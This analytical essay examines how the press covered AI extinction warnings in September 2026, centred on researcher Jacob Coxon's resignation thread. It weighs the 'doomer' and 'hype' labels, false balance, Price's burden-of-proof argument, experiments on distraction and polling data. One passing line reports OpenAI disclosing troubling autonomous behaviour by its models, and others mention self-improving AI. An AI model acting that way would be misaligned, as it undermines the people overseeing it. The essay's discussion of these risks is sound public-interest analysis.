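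Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But the scepticism could easily come first, because someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This is only slight evidence against the idea that sceptics just need more information, because a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so each side has some grounds for calling the other ill-informed.

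The way Field recruited respondents limits what the survey can show. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students and 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the study. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore more useful for seeing which beliefs go together than for estimating how many experts hold them.

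The survey is also getting old. In it, 42% of respondents agreed that AI better at research than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Fewer might agree after the events of 2026.

### When is balance false?

False balance means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence or expert opinion does not support treating them as equals. The usual example is climate change. For years, news organisations set a sceptic against a climate scientist as if the field were evenly split, although nearly all climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet. An editor could have spotted the mistake by comparing the sceptics' share of the coverage with their share of the field.

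This check is hard to apply to AI because the share of researchers on each side depends on the question. Field's respondents gave the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated an average rating of 3.13, close to the midpoint. On this evidence, a programme could fairly invite one sceptic and one worried researcher to discuss that claim. But 77% of respondents thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, so inviting the same two guests to discuss that question would give the sceptic too much weight.

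The shares also depend on who counts as an expert. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) argues that most of the AI industry's predictions have been wrong and that working in it makes people less reliable commentators. Lambert also thinks that life inside the labs skews people's judgement, but he writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the researchers who bet early on AI's progress "have been right again and again". He adds that this doesn't make their next forecast right. An editor who follows Ball will leave out the people who have worked with the newest models, while one who ignores him may rely too heavily on people with money and careers at stake.

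Equal time can mislead even when the two sides are equally large. The median answer to most of the disaster questions in the AI Impacts surveys was 5%, so typical experts are much less certain of disaster than Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99% or more, and somewhat more worried than LeCun. A debate between Yampolskiy and LeCun would look balanced but leave out the typical view. A more representative debate would often have two guests who both think catastrophe unlikely but disagree about how much to do to prevent it, and few producers would be eager to book them.

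The opposite mistake is to present agreement within a small group as agreement across the field. A story that quotes Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton has four sources, but all of them worked for the same company.

### From Coxon's argument to Coxon

Critics soon turned to how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, complained that he was neither senior nor highly specialised and that national news coverage left out his "very short tenure". Coxon had confirmed to Axios the day after he posted that he had worked there for four months, so journalists could have reported it. But the complaint is justified for some of the coverage, since Mediaite had reported that he spent three years at the company.

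The Daily Wire also said that Coxon "clearly" joined Anthropic already thinking of quitting. Four months is a short stay, but it fits just as well with a man who hoped to find a more responsible lab and was disappointed. If he had planned his exit from the start for his own benefit, he could have waited another two months and kept the shares.

The claim that Coxon briefed a newspaper in advance is well supported. Lambert reports Coxon's arrangement with the *Journal*, which published its story on the same day as the thread, and the story was one of the better accounts. The arrangement shows that Coxon wanted attention, which he never hid.

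The evidence that a publicity firm helped Coxon is much weaker. On 24 September, the online publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, alleged that DEY., a firm that represents several prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the conservative forum Free Republic, repeats Pirate Wires' summary and so adds no independent evidence.

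The summary leaves out important dates. If Coxon hired help after journalists had begun to overwhelm him, an earlier denial could have been true when he made it. Pirate Wires also alleged, citing a single source, that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent voice on extinction risk, to overlap with Coxon's announcement, which would suggest planning before the thread. If both allegations are true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and they would have reason to trust his other statements less, but that wouldn't weaken the argument about racing labs.

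According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, the reach of Coxon's message also prompted conspiracy theories. Lambert objected to people in the field "scapegoating [Coxon] individually", sometimes based on his account's metadata. Lambert thought the publicity was coordinated but opportunistic, and that nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far it would spread.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

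Reporters had good reason to look into Coxon's background. His most quoted sentence was testimony about what people in the labs believe, and outsiders can't hear what those people say to each other. It is sensible to ask of any such witness whether he was in a position to know, whether he gains from being believed, and whether anyone else confirms his account.

Coxon had only a limited view of Anthropic after four months there, but his colleagues' confirmation makes up for much of that. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the Daily Wire's complaint that Coxon was too junior doesn't help its case, because someone more senior would probably have sounded more alarmed. The argument that a commercial race leads labs to cut corners depends even less on trusting Coxon, because its merit is the same whether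 a founder or a new recruit makes it.

Money is relevant too, especially because critics often say that such warnings advertise AI companies. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning worked as an advertisement for the whole industry, and would probably lose money if it brought about the slowdown he wanted.

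Giving up the Anthropic shares is therefore decent evidence that he meant what he said. If a sincere person is ten times as likely as a publicity-seeker to walk away from shares two months early, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour sincerity by ten to one. Giving up the shares is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Reporters who treat the lost shares as support for the forecast and critics who treat his short tenure as a refutation make the same kind of mistake.

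### Journalists on their own coverage

Several journalists were unhappy with how their profession had handled the story. Kurtz didn't think most of the media had joined "the doomsayers", but he blamed the volume of coverage for the sense of an impending crisis. He also personalised the dispute, introducing Coxon in his column as "a guy no one's ever heard of" and describing him as enjoying his "15 seconds of fame". On the Media, public radio's weekly programme about journalism, took up the subject on 19 September in *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026) and described the debate as "feverish".

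Emily Forlini, a reporter who covers AI every day, made the most practical criticism of Coxon's thread. A friend who writes about arts and culture had asked her what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", and she found no answer in the thread. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that it was vague and came without proof. Coxon had released no emails or screenshots and named no project that someone could shut down. Forlini quoted two other journalists who agreed. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company.

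Their complaint helps explain why so much of the coverage was about Coxon. If he had published internal documents, reporters could have checked them and asked the executives concerned to explain themselves. But the critics assume that there was hidden misconduct to expose, whereas Coxon was worried about where the race would lead, which no document could prove. Forlini was also a little unfair in writing that Coxon suggested no new legislation. Coxon wrote in his thread that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities "may" be needed, though he didn't say who would enforce it.

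Forlini still thought the warning was worth having, and that its vagueness might even encourage other researchers to speak up without feeling they had to prove a case. But reporters would have the same difficulty with those researchers, and would probably start by checking how long each had worked there.

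## What do the labels "doomer" and "hype" do to a warning?

Many critics in September 2026 used labels instead of checking facts about a researcher, such as how long they had worked at a lab. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive name for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Critics call a warning "hype" when they think it serves as advertising. People who believe that a speaker is a born pessimist, or is selling something, may see no need to look at the argument.

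### From internet slang to headlines

People were using "doomer" long before ChatGPT. By 2008, members of forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to fall, were using it as slang for those among them who expected society to collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying". The next year, the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in the *New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe, and the debate over his essay introduced the word to a general audience.

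The term "p(doom)" began as notation, with "p" standing for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. It remained insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public. In September 2026, Axios reported an "online panic" among millions of people who had just discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. By then "doomer" was common enough that Fortune used it in the headline of Lichtenberg's article about Coxon.

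The older meaning of "doomer" doesn't fit most of the people who now get the label. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked climate "doomism" because he thought it led to the same inaction as denial. Coxon called himself optimistic about coordination and wanted the labs to slow down. His critics mostly worry that warnings like his will produce the wrong laws, not that they will make people give up.

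The label "doomer" also links AI researchers to other people's failed forecasts. The writer Andrew Doyle, who takes Coxon seriously, thinks it is "all too easy" to dismiss such statements as doom-mongering. He mentions Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that humans would be extinct by 2026. That mistake is a fair reason to distrust him, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can control superintelligence.

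### One word for several views

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who think AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices from people who think it is highly probable. It says many AI researchers and heads of AI labs hold the first view. Its example of someone with the second view is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It adds that people with the second view generally still think prevention is worth trying.

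In 2026, commentators used "doomer" or a close relative, such as "doomsaying", for people with very different estimates and proposals.

| Person | Estimate | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | nobody should build superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | labs should slow down but keep building |
| Elon Musk | as high as 20% | a slowdown, though his own company builds AI |
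| Jacob Coxon | 10% for extinction within ten years if companies don't get AI under control | agreements between labs, perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing, but the proposals clearly conflict. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic keep working towards systems that Yudkowsky wants nobody to build. People whose main contribution is a policy are also called doomers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host a podcast that criticises AI hype. The description of their episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) refers to Senator Sanders's "descent into doomerism" after he hosted a panel on existential risk.

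A person's estimate of the risk is a poor guide to whether they get called a doomer. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when asked for her p(doom). When the interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, she said it was "more like 15%". Coxon gave a lower figure but was at the centre of a "doomer moment". The same entry cites the writer Isaac King's argument that stating a high p(doom) works partly as a sign of membership in a social group. If so, some people may choose their number partly to fit in with their friends.

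*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues against the label. Its author had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but people at a party gave several other definitions. The post mainly objects that the word turns a belief that people can revise when the evidence changes into an identity that they tend to defend. The author prefers a description such as "people who assign 80+% to doom", or "AI pessimist" if a short name is necessary.

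The objection is plausible, but the author supports it with reasoning and a conversation at a party, not measurements. People who use the word can also reply that they need a name for a real cluster of views. "AI pessimist" is a poor substitute because it also fits Bender, who is very critical of AI but rejects the extinction argument.

Opinions about AI also differ on more than one question. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* describes the debate as three-sided. A reader who commented on the post agreed that some people dismiss the danger of extinction but worry about who gains power through AI, while others dismiss both dangers. But the reader thought the three-sided description still left out too much. Bengio, for example, worries about both dangers, while Yudkowsky is extremely worried about extinction and fairly relaxed about power. A journalist who calls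 both men doomers hides a disagreement that matters for policy, because someone worried about concentrated power may object to putting one government or company in charge of the most capable AI.

### The argument that warnings are advertising

*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, by the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), makes the best version of the hype argument, and does so without accusing anyone of lying. Serazio argues that because AI is extraordinarily expensive to build and its business model is still speculative, companies need investors and customers to believe in a product far more powerful than today's. A warning that AI could kill everyone encourages that belief. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. The warning is more convincing when it comes from someone who helped build the technology.

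Serazio also points out that the warnings have not deterred investors. In March 2023, Musk and other prominent figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. By October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering going public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. Serazio concludes that Coxon and Amodei's warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but accepts that the risks may also be real.

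Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, applies the same reasoning to investors. A technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also looks worth a massive share of society's resources.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball thinks journalists might go along with this because the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. He thinks the men now seem to believe it themselves. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball wanted interviewers to ask why building AI makes someone an authority on human extinction.

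Critics use the word "criti-hype" for frightening claims that flatter a technology. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote about it in an essay on technology criticism called *You're Doing It Wrong*. In the introduction to an interview with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, Vice describes criti-hype as a kind of "techno doomerism" and admits that its own technology desk was often fond of it. So a journalist with nothing to sell can produce criti-hype by accepting a company's claims about its own power and then worrying about that power. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word more narrowly for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology, and applies it to Coxon and Hubinger.

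The argument is weakest in moving from "this makes AI sound powerful" to "this helps to sell AI". Investment also grew after ChatGPT became popular, so the money might have arrived without any warnings. Serazio's own study of more than 70 television commercials for AI gives another reason for doubt. He found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with companies paying to tell viewers that AI could organise a book club or help with a child's fan letter. Companies may want households to find AI harmless and investors to find it awe-inspiring, but the same warning reaches both audiences.

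In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) calls apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon's apocalyptic claims, she got many messages, including some from readers who couldn't see how a company benefits from saying that its industry might end humanity, which she thought was a fair question.

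Calling a warning hype combines three separate issues: whether the speaker believes it, who profits from it and whether it is true. Neither the speaker's sincerity nor anyone's profit shows whether the warning is true. A company that sells flood insurance benefits when homeowners fear floods, but the homeowners can still find out whether they live on a flood plain.

### Does the speaker believe it?

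Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote in the thread, "This is not a marketing stunt" (The Washington Times, 2026). The denial is weak evidence, because anyone running a marketing stunt would also deny it. His claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private is more useful. If they expressed fear only to advertise, they would have no reason to tone it down in public and keep expressing it to colleagues. It is Coxon's word against his critics', but colleagues who were in a position to know backed his account.

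The software engineer Sean Goedecke gives better evidence of sincerity in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Yudkowsky has argued in papers since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist then, so he couldn't have been trying to raise their valuations. Goedecke himself finds the danger "too silly to credit", but thinks people who have spelled out their reasons for two decades deserve to be treated as sincere.

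David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns to reduce AI risk, made the same argument to Canadian members of parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate PR stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades. But he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. People can use an old idea for new purposes, so the history of these concerns is better evidence that those who held them early were sincere than that an executive is sincere when repeating them shortly before selling shares.

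A person could sincerely believe the warnings and still work at an AI lab, although some people think that working there proves the warnings insincere. Marks described one reason to do so, the fear of less responsible competitors. Goedecke gives another, which is that many researchers believe the first superintelligence will pull ahead quickly and be able to stop its rivals. If they are right, a person who fears a badly designed superintelligence has a reason to try to build a safe one first. This reasoning may be wrong, and it is convenient for anyone who enjoys the job.

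### Who profits?

People on both the left and the right suspect a financial motive behind the warnings. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, in the conservative Daily Wire, makes this complaint, as does the socialist magazine Jacobin. The timing of Hubinger's post gave them grounds for suspicion. Axios noted that he published his estimate weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. It also noted that people widely saw the post as either a terrible communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", though these explanations conflict.

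The early evidence suggests that the warnings hurt the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by 10 September the thread had led "countless" members of Congress to call for new AI regulations. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who often argues against AI hype, took the warnings literally, which no company would want a potential customer to do. He concluded from the posts by Anthropic's staff that they believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping.

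Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks also fell in the days after the thread. But a few days' prices are weak evidence, since markets fall for many reasons and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time.

An established lab might welcome expensive safety tests that a small competitor can't afford, so a company that calls for rules isn't necessarily acting against its own interests. But a ban on superintelligence, which Sanders has proposed, would stop the labs from building their most ambitious product, and so would the temporary ban that Coxon thought might be necessary. The slower pace that Amodei called for would leave Anthropic in business. The marketing explanation therefore fits a chief executive's call for manageable rules much better than a former employee's call for a halt.

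Employees and employers can also have different interests. Coxon gave up unvested shares by resigning, but Jan Leike took a job at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so leaving a lab is not always such a sacrifice. Scientists outside the companies, such as Krueger, have no model to sell, but they may gain research funding or attention if people fear AI. Lennard thinks the same people are likely to profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety. That may be true of the lab owners who fund both, but it doesn't describe a university professor well.

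### Is the claim true?

An executive's financial interest makes a warning weaker evidence. If executives would give the same warning whether the risk was high or low, the public learns nothing about the risk from hearing it. But the financial interest doesn't lower the risk. At most, the hype charge is a reason to disregard the warning, and people still need to examine the technology to judge the risk.

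Jones does raise the technical question, saying there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, the process Hubinger fears. Axios, though, reported that in the past year frontier AI had made "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Those leaps don't amount to an AI that builds its own successors, but someone who expected such an AI would predict them. Some of AI's harshest critics have also tired of the hype charge. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer object to AI because of its links with the far right and its effect on jobs, but they think calling everything hype is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

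In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the editorial had overlooked a basic principle of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

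Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could fail. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official asked whether they wanted to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its own engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Thiokol's engineers didn't have to prove that the seals would fail for their warning to deserve attention.

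Price suggests the safety record of commercial aviation as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or around one accident in 10 million flights. Even at that level, an extinction risk to 8 billion people would mean 800 expected deaths. Hubinger's 10% is a million times higher than Price's limit. Yann LeCun has put the chance below 0.01%, which could still be hundreds of times above that limit.

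Price's principle is about when to take a danger seriously, and it doesn't imply that governments should ban AI. But it creates an unequal burden of proof. A scientist who says the danger deserves study only needs to show that it is not negligible, while one who wants to drop the subject must be almost certain that the danger is negligible. Price compares this to an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. He thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain, especially when leading researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley disagreed with them.

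A sceptic can object that this reasoning would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In their example, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward, or threatens a harm, so vast that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. Price answers that people should rely on experts to decide which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

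Both parts of the answer have a weakness. Price notes that the *Challenger* engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that researchers fear, so it is less clear who counts as an expert. The probability estimates are also unreliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one wording of the question produced a median of 5% and another a median just below Price's limit. This unreliability weakens Price's answer more than his principle, because dismissing the danger would require near-certainty, which an unreliable estimate can't provide.

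### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Lennard leaves aside what the executives believe and argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already causes. She found the timing suspicious because the executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) goes further and says the AI industry uses the threat of apocalypse to "misdirect both opposition and regulation". Ball also calls apocalyptic fantasies a distraction.

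If warnings of extinction distract the public from AI's immediate harms, people who read about extinction should become less worried about biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

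One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

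This table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value corrects for the number of tests the researchers ran, and by convention a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
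| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the distraction charge were right, all seven ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment did, and that fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check the earlier results, found a small rise instead. The only significant change in a rating of immediate harm was an increase. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

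However, participants rated the impact of existential harm, if it happened, about the same as that of immediate harm. Someone who had human extinction in mind would presumably rate it higher than misinformation, so participants may have used the scale loosely. If so, the one sign of distraction is less worrying, but the lack of a clear effect on impact is also less reassuring.

Reading five headlines in a survey is also very different from living through September 2026, when people heard about extinction on television, in podcasts and from friends for weeks. People may be able to hold two worries for a few minutes but tire of one of them over a month. The participants were volunteers from a paid survey site, and they answered in 2024, before most people had heard extinction warnings from lab employees. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test whether calling a researcher a "doomer", or a warning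 "hype", makes people discount the warning.

These experiments barely address another complaint from critics, that extinction warnings take up time politicians could spend on present harms. People can add a worry without giving one up, as Goedecke says, but legislators have limited time. Axios reported that Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", and senators can't spend the same hour on electricity bills or deepfakes. Someone could test for this effect by counting hearings and bills on present harms before and after a wave of extinction coverage, although other events would affect those numbers too.

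Price accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. His case is strongest where one rule addresses both. If companies had to report serious AI failures, the reports would help a regulator who worries about discrimination as well as one who worries about losing control of superintelligence. His case is weaker for a ban on superintelligence, which would not help someone whose water supply a data centre has already polluted.

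## Did wide coverage change public opinion and policy?

On 30 September, weeks after Coxon's thread, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That figure doesn't by itself show that concern rose after the thread, and much of the concern predated 8 September.

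### How worried were people already?

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, with slightly different wording in the first year.

| Survey dates | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 46% |
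| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 36% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 37% |

Nearly all the rise in the share of people who were mainly concerned came between December 2022 and early August 2023. During those months, ChatGPT was spreading, OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and the heads of the big labs signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The warnings may have contributed to the rise, but so may people's first experience of a capable chatbot. Over the next three years, which included the resignations of Leike and Sharma, the share moved by no more than two points.

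Many people also thought extinction likely well before Coxon resigned. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

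These two surveys are not evidence that fear halved over the winter, because one pollster asked adults, the other asked registered voters, and their questions differed. SmarterArticles compares the 53% from October 2025 with a September 2026 poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and concludes that belief "rose on cue". That comparison has the same problem, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at about 10%, as Hubinger does, could call that a moderate risk without calling extinction likely.

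Jain's poll also shows that the fear had little effect on people's priorities. Only 6% of the voters put AI among their top two issues. While 27% thought extinction likely, only about 2% of all voters both thought so and put AI in their top two. Those who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI that high.

### The polls of September 2026

Politico's poll came first, with the London firm Public First questioning American adults online five days after the thread. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in the Express Tribune, reports that 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". CNN and the pollster SSRS followed a day after that poll closed, according to Kim's South Korean report *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns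 are rising quickly* (2026) covers the Economist/YouGov poll from the same week. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute, also asked about AI in September, and Labow published the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | When and who | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
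| CNN | 16–17 September, 1,206 adults | AI one day surpassing human intelligence | 88% concerned, 12% excited |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults | Future AI threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | September, published 8 October, adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast |

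The last figure comes from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The results differ partly because the polls offered different answers. CNN's two answers add up to 100%, so everybody counted in that result was either concerned or excited. Pew also offers "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that a middle answer has a large effect on the percentages, but that more people are negative about AI than positive in every survey. This is good evidence that the public is wary of AI, but it doesn't show whether the public became warier in September.

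Journalists shortened these results much as they had shortened Coxon's thread. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) bases its headline on the Politico poll, but that majority includes the 26% who called the risk moderate, and the reported results don't measure terror. The word "now" also suggests a change, although the article gives no earlier figure. Reports also describe the question differently. The Express Tribune says it asked about the risk that AI "could" destroy humanity, while SmarterArticles says it asked about the risk that AI "will someday" do so. The difference matters most for the 17%, since someone can be almost certain that AI could kill everyone and still doubt that it will.

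### What would show an effect?

To detect an effect of the thread, a pollster would need to ask the same question just before and just after 8 September. Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, but its previous reading is from March. In March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, compared with 53% and 34% in September. The large increase came earlier, from 44% expecting more harm in April 2025 to 55% in March.

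A change of two points is small enough to be chance, so the coverage had no visible effect on this answer. But the question is about daily life. A person could become frightened of superintelligence in September and still find a chatbot useful for writing emails, so the flat result is weak evidence of whether fear of extinction changed. Quinnipiac's question on human survival is closer to what Coxon warned about, but a single reading of 73% can't show whether the figure rose.

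Other headlines did report a rise in concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings, the Economist/YouGov headline described concerns as "rising quickly", and Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September. The starting point of each rise matters because an increase since the previous year, or even since June, would include the effect of the summer's hacking incidents, which Forlini and Lambert thought had prepared the public for Coxon's message.

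A new question can't supply the missing baseline either. On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether this was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". The answers can't be compared with answers to a question about concern, because "realistic" might mean likely or merely possible.

Interviewing the same people twice makes it easier to tell whether opinion has changed, because the pollster can see which individuals changed their answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI between 17 February and 20 March, then interviewed 1,241 of them again between 16 June and 19 July. If two polls with separate samples each have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, as Annenberg's summer survey does, a gap of nearly 5 points between them can arise by chance, because the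 margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

A third round of interviews in September would still have mixed the effect of the thread with that of the hacks. Interviewers could try to separate them by asking people which stories they had heard about. Suppose concern rose from 50% to 54% among people who knew only about the hacks, and from 52% to 62% among people who knew about both. The thread might then explain the 6-point difference between the two increases. This assumes that concern would have risen equally in both groups without the thread, which is doubtful because people who follow AI news closely enough to hear about both may react more strongly to all of it.

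The events also came close together. Amodei published his essay four days after the thread, and OpenAI announced six more cases of troubling behaviour by its models on 17 September. Politico's interviews started the day after the essay, so even with a perfect reading of public opinion from 7 September, the pollsters could not have separated Coxon's effect from Amodei's.

### Liberals became more worried

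American liberals have become more worried since 2023 that AI could end humanity, while conservatives' level of concern has hardly changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

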